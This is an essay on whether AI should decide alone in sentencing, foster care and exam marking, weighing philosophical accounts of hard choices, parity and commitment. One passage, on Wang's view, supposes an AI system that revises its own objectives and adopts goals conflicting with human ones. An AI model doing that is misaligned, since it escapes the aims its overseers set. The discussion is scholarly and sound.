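# Should AI decide alone where values often conflict? Sentencing, foster care and student evaluation

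## The question and the three kinds of decision

A judge has to sentence a 22-year-old man for his third burglary. A caseworker at a child welfare agency has to decide whether a six-year-old girl can stay with her mother, who has started using drugs again. An examiner has to decide whether an essay on a state English test deserves one more point, which would turn a fail into a pass. Public bodies make decisions like these every day, and software can now score offenders, families and essays. The question is whether the software's output should be allowed to take effect without a person deciding the case.

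The three decisions belong together because each regularly involves a value conflict, in which the values that bear on the decision favour different options and there is no agreed way to rank them. Some apparent conflicts disappear once people say more exactly what they mean by "fair" or "safe". *Guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges* (2021), which uses sentencing algorithms as its example, counts a conflict as genuine only if such clarification cannot resolve it. Even a genuine conflict may have a best answer, for instance when a small loss in one value brings a large gain in another. In hard cases, each option is better in some respects, none is best overall, and the options are not equal either. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, calls such options "on a par".

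People already let software trade stocks, vet bank loans and drive cars, as Kozlovski (2023) points out in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, so high stakes alone do not explain the worry. The worry also applies to simple technology, because an institution can let a weighted checklist decide a case alone just as it can a large language model. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, found that most risk instruments now in use rest on older statistical formulas. It identified only one working application of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Texas officials likewise stress that the engine that scores written answers on the state's school tests is not generative AI like ChatGPT, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

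### How long a sentence

The burglar's sentence is meant to match the wrong he did and how much he is to blame for it (desert), discourage him and others from burglary (deterrence), protect the public while he is in prison, and rehabilitate him so that he no longer steals after release. England's Sentencing Act 2020 requires courts to consider punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), rehabilitation, public protection and reparation to victims, but does not rank them.

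These purposes can conflict over a single fact. The burglar is twenty-two, which arguably makes him less to blame than a man of forty, so desert favours a shorter sentence. But young men reoffend more often than older ones, so public protection favours a longer one. The Marshall Project's *The New Science of Sentencing* (2015) describes age, employment history and criminal record as standard inputs to the risk scores that American courts use. The burglar's earlier convictions predict further burglaries, but he has already served his time for them, and theorists of desert disagree about whether they make him more blameworthy now. If he has just found steady work, he would probably lose the job if he went to prison, which is a reason to prefer a sentence in the community.

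A judge who has all these facts and gets none of them wrong still has to decide which purpose should prevail in this case.

### Where a child lives

Foster care involves two decisions. The first, removal, is whether to take a child out of her parents' home. The second, placement, is where she should live next: with a relative, with a foster family or in a group home, and later perhaps back with her parents or with an adoptive family.

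The legal standard for both is the "best interests of the child". The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes those interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. England's Children Act 1989 goes further and makes the child's welfare the court's paramount consideration. Its checklist for courts includes the child's wishes and needs, the harm she has suffered or risks suffering, the likely effect of a change in her circumstances, and how capable her parents are. Removal usually requires more, since an agency may not take a child merely because a better home is available. An English court, for example, can make a care order only if the child is suffering or is likely to suffer significant harm.

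The best-interests standard puts the child's interests first but gives much less guidance on how to weigh those interests against one another. For the girl whose mother has relapsed, safety favours removal, while family ties favour letting her stay. Stability could favour either, because life with a relapsing parent is unstable and a child in foster care may move several times. If the agency removes her, it might have to choose between an aunt in another county, who would keep her within the family, and a foster family four streets away, who would let her keep her school and friends. The phrase "best interests" doesn't specify whether family ties should outweigh staying at the same school.

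Official policy contains the same tension. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the US federal agency for child welfare, announced in May 2026 that it would fund trials of predictive software in this field. Its stated aims were to keep families together where appropriate and to quickly place children who need a placement (ACF, 2026). *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Nebraska DHHS, 2026) lists the state's aims, which include spotting risk earlier, preventing unnecessary entries into foster care and finding children permanent homes sooner. Better information could serve all of these aims at once for families at very low or very high risk, but for a family in the middle, any gain in safety from removing a child means losing a family tie. Someone has to decide whether the gain is worth that loss.

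### What mark a piece of work deserves

Marking is the easiest of the three decisions when questions are multiple-choice, because a machine can compare answers with a key without settling any value conflict. But open-ended questions require a marker to judge what makes an answer good, and Texas has redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, to include more of these and fewer multiple-choice questions.

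Suppose one student writes a correct, orderly essay that repeats the lesson, while another makes an argument that nobody else in the class thought of but gets two facts wrong. The first essay deserves a higher mark for accuracy, and the second for originality. A teacher who knows that the second student began learning English two years ago may also want to reward effort, but an examiner marking an anonymous script cannot take that into account. Universities and employers also rely on marks being comparable, so that equal marks mean equal work. Examiners make marks comparable by deciding in advance what earns credit, but this makes original answers harder to mark because a marking scheme cannot list ideas that its writers did not expect.

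How much each of these should count depends partly on what the mark is for, and a mark usually has several uses. Texas sorts students into four performance levels, from "did not meet" to "masters". Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, told KSAT that a couple of points can decide whether a student graduates or has to do remedial hours. The same scores count toward schools' A-to-F ratings, and the state can replace a district's elected board after several years of poor results. A teacher who marks generously to encourage a struggling writer may be doing the right thing for that student but making comparisons between schools less reliable.

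### Predicting a fact and settling a value question

Each decision involves questions of fact and questions of value. In sentencing, whether a man will reoffend is a question of fact, although nobody can know the answer yet. How much weight to give that risk against his youth, or against what he deserves, is a question of value that nobody can answer from records of past offenders.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi set out the difference in symbols. Let $Y$ be the outcome a court wants to predict, such as rearrest, a new conviction or failure to appear for trial. A risk tool takes recorded facts $X$, such as age and criminal history, and produces a prediction $\widehat{Y}_M = f(X)$. A judge also forms a prediction, $\widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for relevant things missing from the records, such as remorse, and $\varepsilon$ for irrelevant influences, such as fatigue. The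 decision, $D$, is separate from both predictions, and judges may also weigh considerations that are not part of $\widehat{Y}$ when they reach it, such as deterrence and retribution.

A value question arises even before those other purposes come in. A risk tool outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose how high it must be to count as "high risk". Suppose a tool gives each of 100 burglars a 35% chance of reoffending and is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match what actually happens. About 35 of them will reoffend and about 65 will not. If the court treats 35% as high risk and adds a year to each sentence, about 65 people who would not have reoffended spend an extra year in prison. If the court sets the threshold at 45%, all 100 go home a year earlier, including the 35 or so who will reoffend. More data would not show which threshold is right, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi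 call the choice normative rather than empirical.

Virginia's sentencing guidelines, for example, permit alternative sentences for the "lowest risk" drug and property offenders. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, reports that in 2016 about 46% of the offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk. People had to decide where "low" should end and that only drug and property offenders should benefit, because the risk formula could not determine either. Choosing $Y$ also involves values. A tool that predicts any rearrest treats a shoplifting charge and an armed robbery as the same kind of failure unless its makers decide otherwise.

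The same division applies to foster care. A model may accurately estimate the risk that a child will be harmed at home, but the estimate doesn't determine how high that risk must be to justify breaking up a family.

Marking is different, because no later event reveals what an essay deserved. The Texas Education Agency built its scoring engine from thousands of answers that people had scored, and programmed it to score as a person would, so the engine predicts a human judgment. The people who wrote the marking criteria and scored the sample decided how to weigh accuracy against originality, and the engine applies their weighting to every new answer. If they weighed the two badly, the engine will repeat their mistake even if it predicts their scores perfectly.

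Values can also conflict over which tool to use. The article on ethical guidelines describes a hypothetical sentencing algorithm that predicts reoffending more accurately than unaided judges do, but whose maker keeps the inputs secret to protect its profits. A court that adopts it gains accuracy but gives up transparency. Whether to adopt such a tool is a policy decision that a court system makes once, for all defendants, whereas the length of the burglar's prison term is a decision about one person.

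### From advisory tool to autonomous system

Machines can take part in these decisions to very different degrees. Chang contrasts a machine that is a "mere aid", like a calculator that works out a tip, with a "substitute" that makes the choice itself, and there are many possible roles between the two.

An advisory tool gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. It may supply only a probability, which a judge can treat as decisive, give some weight or ignore. It can also propose a particular outcome. Courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak are piloting a system that analyses similar past cases and recommends a sentencing range, according to *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026), and Chinese courts use AI to draft decisions in simple cases. In a more automated arrangement, with a human "on the loop", the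 output takes effect unless a person steps in to stop it. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. A system can be autonomous in this sense even though people designed it, audit a sample of its results and hear complaints afterwards. A system can also decide most cases itself and hand the rest back to a person.

A system's official description may not match its place on this scale. A tool described as advisory is close to autonomous in practice if a judge follows every recommendation without looking at the file. In *AI in Assessment*, an opinion piece on exam marking, Ravindran warns that a human reviewer at the end of an automated process may provide oversight in theory only.

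As of October 2026, AI has more autonomy in marking than in sentencing or foster care. In sentencing, machines advise judges, who make the decisions, and *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* reports no model anywhere in which AI replaces the judge. In foster care, StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* describes pilots, due to start on September 30, that cover hotline calls, placements and permanent homes. The ACF's head, Alex Adams, calls them "decision support, not decision making". In marking, Texas lets an engine score written answers while people review a quarter of the scores, but England's exam regulator, Ofqual, holds that AI cannot be the sole marker in regulated qualifications.

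### The two opposing arguments

Opponents of AI autonomy argue that no machine should decide alone in these domains because hard cases are so common there. In their view, a hard case has no right answer, so someone must commit to one value over another. Kozlovski argues that people who delegate that commitment give up the power to shape who they are and what their society puts first.

Their critics reply that two judges, caseworkers or examiners may reach different answers on the same case, a variation that researchers call noise. The critics argue that if the outcome already depends on who handles the case, a machine that treats like cases alike may be no worse and could well be fairer.

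## What makes a case hard

The argument against AI autonomy depends on the existence of hard cases, in which no option is best and yet the options are not equal. Philosophers disagree about whether any case fits that description. A caseworker who cannot choose between two homes for a child may not know enough about them, or may be unsure how to apply a vague word, and in either situation one home could still be best.

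A case can have high stakes and still be easy. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) distinguishes big choices, which have large consequences, from hard ones. Marrying the person you love is a big choice but may be an easy one, while choosing between holidays in Italy and Ethiopia may be hard even though little depends on it. Taking a child away from a father who has twice broken her arm changes her whole life, but few caseworkers would hesitate to do it.

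Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) starts from the perspective of the person choosing, to whom neither option seems at least as good as the other overall. There are at least five possible explanations for why it seems that way, and what would settle the case depends on which one is correct.

### Five explanations

Suppose the agency has decided to remove the six-year-old girl whose mother has relapsed, and has to place her with either her aunt in another county or the foster family four streets away.

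The caseworker may not know some of the facts, such as whether the aunt's health will hold up or how well the girl copes with new schools. She may also not know how much family ties matter compared with friendships, if there is a truth about that. Goodman's test is to ask whether the choice would still be hard for someone with perfect knowledge of both the facts and the values. If not, more information or more careful thought would settle it, at least in principle.

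A case may also be hard because a word in the question is vague, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* defines as having borderline cases. If an agency's policy is to prefer placements "near" the child's school and the aunt lives twenty-five miles away, the caseworker can't determine whether that is near by measuring the distance. The agency can settle the question by stipulating that "near" means within twenty miles.

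The two homes might instead be incomparable, meaning that no overall comparison between them holds. This is easy to confuse with incommensurability, which in Chang's usage means only that there is no common unit for measuring the options. A safe home is obviously worth more than a part in the school play, even though nobody can say in units how much more. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that many options are incomparable and that people can still choose rationally between them. If a pear and a banana are incomparable, he thought, wanting the pear is enough to make choosing it rational. Chang answers that if Raz already counted the want when he compared the fruits, he is counting it twice, and if he did not, he has switched to a different choice. If she is right, nothing can settle a choice between incomparable homes, and the caseworker can only "plump" for one, Chang's word for selecting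 without guidance from reasons.

In an exact tie, the options are equally good. If two foster families matched in every respect that matters to the girl, nobody could fault the caseworker for tossing a coin.

Chang's own explanation is parity. She thinks the difference in value between two options has a size and a direction. If one home is better, the difference points towards that home. If the homes are equally good, the size of the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but has no direction. Chang thinks this is possible because values have qualities as well as quantities. Living with family is good in a different way from living near friends, and two homes that are good in very different ways can still be similar in overall value.

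More information would not settle a choice between options on a par, because someone who knew everything about them would still find neither better. Chang also thinks tossing a coin would be irrational. In her view, a person can either commit to one consideration, which gives it extra weight, or drift into one of the options without committing to anything. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, accepts picking arbitrarily when someone is torn between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but thinks it often seems unfitting in weightier cases. A caseworker who tossed a coin over the girl's home would probably lose her job, even if she had truly found neither home better.

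### The small-improvement argument

Chang uses the small-improvement argument to show that a hard case is not an exact tie. Let A be the aunt's home and B the foster family's. A+ is the aunt's home after a move to a slightly bigger flat, where the girl would have her own room instead of sharing with a cousin. Every step compares the homes by the girl's welfare, because the argument would fail if the standard changed halfway through.

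1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. Since A+ is better than A but not better than B, A and B are not equally good.
5. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

If two options are exactly tied, a small improvement to either one breaks the tie, just as an extra spoonful of flour in one of two balanced sacks tips the scale. The extra bedroom does not settle the choice between the homes, because a caseworker who was torn before is still torn. If the improvement is so slight that she might have misjudged it, Chang suggests making it bigger, until A+ is definitely better than A.

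A critic will usually attack premise 1 or premise 3. Both rest on the caseworker's judgment, and the caseworker may fail to see that A+ is better than B even if it is. Chang cites research by Messerli and Reuter (2016) suggesting that people do make judgments of this form, but those judgments can be wrong.

The argument also shows only how the two homes do not compare. Raz used almost the same test in 1986 and concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang grants that the argument, taken alone, is consistent with vagueness. Someone who accepts the argument can rule out a tie but still has to choose among incomparability, vagueness and parity.

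### The chaining argument

Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, divides Chang's case for parity into three parts. Chang has to show that none of the three usual relations holds between the options, that the options are nevertheless comparable, and that vagueness doesn't explain why none of the relations seems to hold. For comparability she relies on the chaining argument from *The possibility of parity* (2002).

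A terrible foster home four streets away, where nobody talks to the children and the fridge is often empty, would plainly be worse than the aunt's home, so the two would be comparable. That foster home could then be improved in one small respect at a time, first with a little more food, then with someone reading to the children on Sundays, until it was as good as the real foster family's home. Chang claims that one small improvement in a single respect cannot make two comparable homes incomparable. If that is right, the real foster home is also comparable with the aunt's. Since the small-improvement argument has already ruled out better, worse and equally good, there must then be a fourth way for the homes to compare.

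Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this looks like the sorites fallacy, in which someone with £1 is not rich, one more pound never makes a person rich, and so someone with a million pounds is not rich. "Comparable with the aunt's home" may be vague in the way that "rich" is, so comparability could end somewhere along the chain even though nobody can identify the step. Chang had defended her argument by denying that hard cases are borderline cases of "better". Elson points out that some options could still be clearly incomparable, with a blurred boundary between them and the comparable ones.

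Elson's objection means that the chain cannot prove the two homes are comparable, though it doesn't show that they are incomparable. Chang then has to rely more on her other argument against incomparability, that people who agonise over careers or places to live seem to be reasoning their way to a choice, which they couldn't do if they could only pick arbitrarily.

### A best answer that nobody can know

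Epistemicists hold that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, even when nobody can find out which. They would reject premise 3 of the small-improvement argument, because A+ might be better than B without the caseworker being able to tell. Wang, who disagrees, calls this a minority position. It is attractive, though, because people often feel just as torn over questions that certainly have an answer, such as which of two medical treatments will work.

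Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* (2022), finds epistemicism hard to believe. It would mean that for every pair of very different careers, there is a precise truth about whether one more dollar of salary makes one of them better. For the girl, there would be an exact number of minutes on the train at which the aunt's home stopped being the better one. But an epistemicist can admit that this sounds strange and still accept it, as some philosophers accept that an exact number of hairs marks the boundary of baldness.

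In *Hard Choices*, Chang makes a stronger argument, about choices where the chooser is the authority. If you taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie and find neither tastier, there is no hidden fact about which tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the pie may still not be tastier than the sorbet. She says the same of choosing between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headaches. You have all the information there is in these choices, so ignorance cannot be what makes them hard.

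No public decision is quite like this. A caseworker has no special authority over what is good for the girl, and a judge has none over what a burglar deserves. Chang answers that once we accept that some choices have this structure, we have less reason to assume that every other difficult choice comes down to ignorance. She adds that a decision requires only what she calls practical certainty, not knowledge. You can be certain enough that you turned off the kitchen light that you don't go back to check, and you can be certain enough in the same way that neither of two options is better. But she also says that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, so it is hardest to reach in the cases that matter here.

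### Broome's vagueness view

The philosopher John Broome thinks that hard cases are borderline cases of the word "better", a view he defends in his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). On his view, there are several acceptable ways to make "better for her" precise in the girl's case, some giving more weight to family and others to staying at the same school. The aunt's home is better on some of them and the foster family's on others. The claim that the aunt's home is better is therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false, like the claim that a man with thinning hair is bald.

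Broome used to rest much of his case on a formal rule, the collapsing principle. Under this rule, if option A is definitely not better than option B, but it is not definite that B is not better than A, then B is definitely better. He now accepts that the rule has exceptions, because of a counterexample from Elson. His main argument in the chapter is about what happens when someone makes several choices in a row.

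Suppose that on Monday the agency can place the girl with her aunt or with the foster family, where she would have her own room. It chooses the aunt. By Tuesday the family has taken in another child, so the girl would have to share a room, but the agency moves her there anyway. She is now worse off than if she had gone to the foster family on Monday. If the aunt's home is on a par with the foster home, whether or not the girl has her own room there, neither decision was wrong. Broome thinks something did go wrong, and he explains it by the vagueness of "better". However we make the word precise, either the foster home with her own room was better than the aunt's, so Monday's choice was wrong, or the aunt's home was better than the foster home with a shared room, so Tuesday's choice was wrong. There may be no answer to which choice was the wrong one.

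Chang accepts that parity permits losses like this, which she calls "normative leakage", and regards them as the trade-off for being free to change direction. She sees nothing irrational in someone turning down a banking job to become an interior designer, then going into banking after all without the bonus originally offered. She adds that if the person had committed herself to design, the commitment might have ruled out the reversal. This is a good defence of changing one's own career, but it works less well for the agency, because the girl would suffer the losses from the agency's freedom to change direction.

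Chang's main reply to Broome is that hard cases are not vague cases, because stipulation settles vague cases but not hard ones. If a man is borderline bald, we can decide to count him as bald, and nothing is left to find out. But if the agency declares that the aunt's home is better, whether it really is better remains as open as before. Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, denies that stipulation settles the question of baldness either. The man resembles bald men in some ways and men with hair in others, so there are still reasons to classify him both ways even after someone stipulates an answer. If Zeller is right, Chang loses her main way of telling hard cases from vague ones, though that wouldn't prove Broome right.

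The dispute is still open. Chang acknowledges that most philosophers who write about it favour some form of indeterminacy, usually vagueness, so parity is also a minority view. But Wang reports that most philosophers in the field agree that some choices would stay hard even for a person who knew all the facts.

### Unclear law and divided opinion

Lawyers use "hard case" differently, to mean a case that the legal rules do not clearly settle. H. L. A. Hart's example in *The Concept of Law* (1961) is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that when a rule does not settle a case, the judge has discretion and must choose, much as a legislator would.

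Ronald Dworkin disagreed, arguing that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that judges must find the answer that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. He thought there was almost always one right answer, even if lawyers could not agree on or prove it. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Under Hart's theory, we can say that the court made new law, but Dworkin thought it had found law that already existed.

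Dworkin later argued, in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), that being uncertain of the right answer is no reason to conclude that there isn't one. Someone who claims that no answer is right has to argue for it, as they would for any other claim. This applies outside the law as well. A caseworker who thinks hard about two homes and finds no reason to prefer either would still need an argument to conclude that neither is better.

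A case can be hard in the lawyer's sense without being hard in Chang's. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, the statute caused the difficulty, since few people would have thought it good for the murderer to inherit. The law can also settle a case that the values leave open. England requires at least three years in prison for a third burglary of a home unless there are exceptional circumstances, so a judge there may have to choose prison over a community sentence even when the purposes of sentencing are evenly matched.

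People may also call a case hard because the public is divided over it, even though each citizen finds it easy. One person thinks it obvious that a third-time burglar belongs in prison, and another thinks it obvious that sending a 22-year-old there is a waste when he has just found work. Their disagreement does not show that the two sentences are on a par, since one person may be mistaken. A vote can decide which opinion prevails, but it can't make one sentence better than the other. A panel of judges could also agree about every value at stake and agree that none of them can say which sentence is best. Wang treats hard choices as a separate problem from moral disagreement because they could remain even if people settled their disagreements.

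### The burglar, the girl and the essay

Suppose the law does leave the judge free to choose between eighteen months in prison for the burglar and a community order with a curfew and unpaid work. She knows how likely he is to reoffend after each, and a guideline defines "young" as under 25. If the two options were tied, a slight improvement to the prison option, such as a good welding course, would make it the better one. If she is still torn after that change, they were not tied, and her remaining difficulty is the conflict between punishing and protecting on one side and rehabilitating on the other. Chang would probably say that the two sentences are on a par, Raz that they are incomparable, and Broome that each is a borderline case of being the better one.

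Chang thinks vagueness is most plausible where options are very similar and somebody has to draw a line among them. The choice between an eighteen-month sentence and a nineteen-month one fits that description. A guideline can stipulate where the line goes, although the extra month still matters to the man who serves it. So choosing an exact number, which is part of what makes sentencing seem hard, may have nothing to do with parity.

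In the girl's case, ignorance is a much bigger problem. Nobody knows whether her mother will stay off drugs or whether a placement will last. The legal test for removing her also contains a vague phrase, "significant harm". A court could make it more precise only by making a value judgment about how much harm a child should have to put up with. The choice between the aunt and the foster family looks like a better candidate for parity, because the two homes are good in very different ways. But a caseworker can rarely rule out that more information would have settled it, and many placements that look hard may only be uncertain.

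An examiner has the whole essay in front of her, so she is missing much less information. Chang herself uses marking as an example. Two papers may both deserve a B, one for its originality and the other for its solid writing. Suppose they are on a par, and the second student then corrects a few clumsy sentences. Her paper is now better than it was, but it may still not be better than the first paper.

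Marks cannot record this. If both papers got 14 out of 20 and the corrections earn the second paper an extra mark, its 15 puts it ahead of the original paper too. Giving each paper a range, such as 12 to 16, does not solve the problem either. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* gives a mathematical proof that intervals of value cannot represent parity.

A marking scheme can change the question an examiner has to answer. If it gives ten marks for accuracy and five for originality, she no longer has to decide which paper is better, only how many marks each one earns, and that question usually has an answer. Her case is then no longer hard, but someone had to decide how many marks accuracy and originality should each carry.

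### Without parity

A reader who rejects parity can still accept much of this. If Raz is right and the options are incomparable, none is best and they are not equal. If Broome is right, neither option is definitely best, and choosing either may be only borderline permissible. His view also offers some guidance that parity does not, because permissibility comes in degrees. As the foster home improves, choosing it becomes more permissible and choosing the aunt's home less so, even while neither is definitely better.

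Epistemicism implies that there is always a best option or an exact tie, but this changes little for the judge in practice. She cannot find the best sentence by collecting more facts, and nobody can later prove that she missed it.

Chang's account of commitment is harder to keep without parity, because she thinks people can create new reasons by committing themselves only when their existing reasons are on a par. A judge who settles a hard case might then only be picking arbitrarily, stipulating an answer, or guessing at one she cannot know, and it is less obvious why a machine should not do any of these for her.

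## The argument that many hard cases rule out autonomy

If a judge can only guess or toss a coin in a hard case, a machine could do it for her. Opponents of AI autonomy therefore need to name something that a person can do in a hard case and a machine cannot. Their answer is commitment. Chang, Goodman and Kozlovski each supply part of the argument, which runs like this:

1. Sentencing, foster care and marking contain many hard cases.
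2. In a hard case, the relevant values do not fix an answer.
3. Settling a case arbitrarily is wrong when a person's liberty, home or record is at stake.
4. The only other way to settle a hard case is for a human being actually to commit to one of the values.
5. Therefore a machine must not settle hard cases.
6. The higher the density of hard cases in a domain, the fewer of its decisions a machine may make alone.

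Epistemicists would reject premise 2 because they think the values determine an answer, even if nobody can find it. But someone who accepts that hard cases exist can still dispute premises 1, 3 and 4 and question whether the conclusions follow.

### Committing and drifting

In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes two sources of reasons. Given reasons come from facts about the options, such as the fact that a community order would let the burglar keep his job. Will-based reasons come from the person choosing. When the given reasons are on a par, she can put her will behind one feature of an option, and that feature then counts for more. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit to intellectual excitement and so give herself most reason to become a philosopher. Another person with the same prospects could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither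 would be making a mistake.

This power has limits. A judge's commitment to deterrence could not make a life sentence right for a burglary, because the given reasons already rule it out. Commitments are also weaker than promises in some ways. A person can make a commitment alone, whereas a promise needs someone else to receive it. A commitment does not bind her in future, and she can withdraw it a moment later.

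A person can also drift, which means deliberately choosing an option without standing behind anything about it. Chang's example is a student who goes to law school because it is the easiest path or will please her parents. A judge would be drifting if she gave the burglar eighteen months because her predecessor usually did. Chang considers drifting rational, since the given reasons allow either option.

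This argument rests on what Chang, in *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, calls the "Activist View" of rational agency. On the more familiar view, a rational person discovers existing reasons and responds to them. Kozlovski compares people on the familiar view to detectives looking for the right answer, and says that in hard cases we are authors instead.

### Why a prediction is not a commitment

Suppose a court trains a system on a judge's last thousand sentences, and the system can predict with 95% accuracy which value she will put first. Letting the system pass sentence for her would save time.

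Chang replied in a talk at Oxford in February 2025. According to Cheng's account, *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that machines may predict how we would commit, but argues that committing also shapes what we value from then on. If the machine acts on its prediction and the judge never commits, the judge never acquires the predicted value, and her values begin to diverge from those the machine attributes to her. Similarly, you are not married until you say "I do" at your wedding, even if a friend knows you will say it.

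The prediction may also be about what people choose when it should be about why they choose it. Wang points out that someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she preferred it, and her choice looks the same in all three cases. Likewise, a thousand lenient sentences look the same whether the judge was committed to rehabilitation or was getting through a long list of cases without much thought.

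The burglar may not care about this, because he gets the same sentence whenever the prediction is right. The loss Chang describes seems to be the judge's. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she compares relying on AI to letting well-meaning parents choose your career, city and spouse. They might choose perfectly good options, but you would become their version of you. This is a good reason to make your own decisions about your life, but a much weaker reason for a judge to make decisions about someone else's, since the purpose of courts is not to develop judges' characters.

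A defender of the argument could answer that the loss falls on the society in whose name the judge acts. Kozlovski extends the idea of commitment to societies. He thinks a society writes part of its own story when it decides whether to prioritize the people who are worst off or those who would benefit most. But a society can make such a decision in a statute, without a judge committing to anything in the burglar's case.

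### Ruling AI out or redesigning it

Goodman argues that hard cases set a permanent limit on AI. Engineers train a machine-learning system by scoring its outputs with an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number. Like an essay mark, that number cannot show that two options are on a par. Goodman concludes that greater intelligence would not help a machine resolve hard cases. Some hard cases also require people to commit to an understanding of what matters to them, and he calls delegating these cases "not only impossible" but "unconscionable".

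Kozlovski admits that it would be simple to write an algorithm that outputs a sentence in a hard case. Goodman's claim that machines cannot resolve such cases therefore makes more sense if resolving a case means more than producing an output. For Wang, an agent resolves a hard case only if deliberation takes it from having no preference to having one. He knows of no technology that lets an AI system revise its own objectives as people revise theirs, and he doubts that we should want one, because such a system might adopt objectives that conflict with ours. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, add that robots have no will or personal authority, so a robot's choice does not create reasons as a person's promise does.

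Chang agrees that machines cannot commit for us, but in *Human in the Loop!* she calls a strict ban on machines that replace human choice unfortunate. She doubts that any government could enforce it worldwide, and such machines are already in use. She wants engineers to redesign AI so that it keeps deciding easy cases but recognises hard ones and asks a person to settle them.

If the redesign fails, however, Chang's position is stricter than Goodman's. She argued in *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021) that AI should then make none of our decisions and serve only as an enhanced calculator. Her example is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid a fox, at some risk to the passenger. She thinks the car would be acting on values that are not ours. Goodman's limit covers only hard cases, and he thinks people should delegate many other decisions to machines. A court could let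 a machine decide sentences in easy cases under Goodman's limit, if it had a way to identify them, but not under Chang's fallback.

### How many cases are hard

The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, which describes Chang's research project, gives fair sentencing as an example of the evaluative decisions that AI increasingly makes. It reports her view that law, health and governance are "rife with hard choices", but gives no figure for any of them. Goodman suggests that hard cases may be far more common than we think, since even a small choice can be hard. These claims are plausible, but they don't measure how common hard cases are.

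To measure the density of hard cases, a researcher would need a test for hardness. She could give judges real case files with two possible sentences, ask which sentence is better, then improve one of them slightly and ask again. If a judge was torn both times, she would count the case as hard. But the judge might be torn because the file had too little information, and the study would then count an uncertain case as hard. An overconfident judge might also see an obvious answer where there is none. Wang thinks that telling a hard case from a tie or from uncertainty takes careful conceptual work, and he doubts that large surveys could rely on respondents to do it. Counting how often judges disagree would not measure hardness either.

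The result would also depend on which options the researcher compared. When sentencing the same burglar, a judge may find it easy to choose prison over a small fine but hard to choose between prison and a demanding community order.

In the interview *how to think rationally*, Chang gives practical reasons for using "really broad conditions" to classify a choice as hard, which would leave many decisions to people. This may be sensible caution in designing a machine, but it would increase the number of cases returned to people without showing that more of them are truly hard. That number is therefore not evidence for premise 1.

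Hard cases are probably more common in some of the three domains than in others. Marking schemes remove many of them from student evaluation, and many difficult foster placements may be difficult only because of uncertainty. Sentencing seems to fit premise 1 best, because its purposes can conflict even when the judge knows as much about the offender as she ever will.

### Whether an arbitrary decision is wrong

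Chang holds that it is never "intrinsically" permissible to settle a hard case by tossing a coin. She means that the relation between the options never permits it, leaving aside outside considerations such as the time it would save. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than her claim, because it also has to rule out being overloaded as an excuse. Most people would reject that excuse from a court when a man might go to prison, but they might accept it from an exam board deciding on a single mark that could not change the student's grade.

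She also thinks a coin toss is intrinsically permissible when options are incomparable or when the difficulty comes from vagueness. So if Raz or Broome is right about hard cases, her theory does not support premise 3. The premise would then have to rest on what public bodies owe the people whose cases they decide.

Laitinen and Sahlgren raise the possibility that a robot could treat every option in a hard case as good enough and flip a coin. Wang lists speed, low cost and perhaps greater fairness as advantages of choosing at random. Since neither of the burglar's possible sentences is worse than the other, a coin toss would not give him a sentence that was wrong on its merits, but nobody could explain to him why he was going to prison. When two children want the last place at a school, a lottery can be fair because it gives each of them the same chance. That reason does not apply to the burglar,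 who is not competing with anyone for his freedom.

A sentencing machine would probably apply fixed weights rather than toss coins, giving the same sentence for the same facts every time. The objection must then be that nobody has committed to the weights, but that also applies to a judge who drifts. Chang calls drifting rational. Goodman judges it much more harshly when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt, who thought that the true moral issue under the Nazis lay with people who went along without conviction. If Goodman is right, premise 3 counts against judges who drift as well as machines.

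Nobody can tell which judges commit to a choice and which drift into one. A court can demand written reasons, but a judge who drifted into an eighteen-month sentence can still write a page about public protection afterwards. Reserving hard cases for people therefore does not ensure that whoever decides them commits to the choice.

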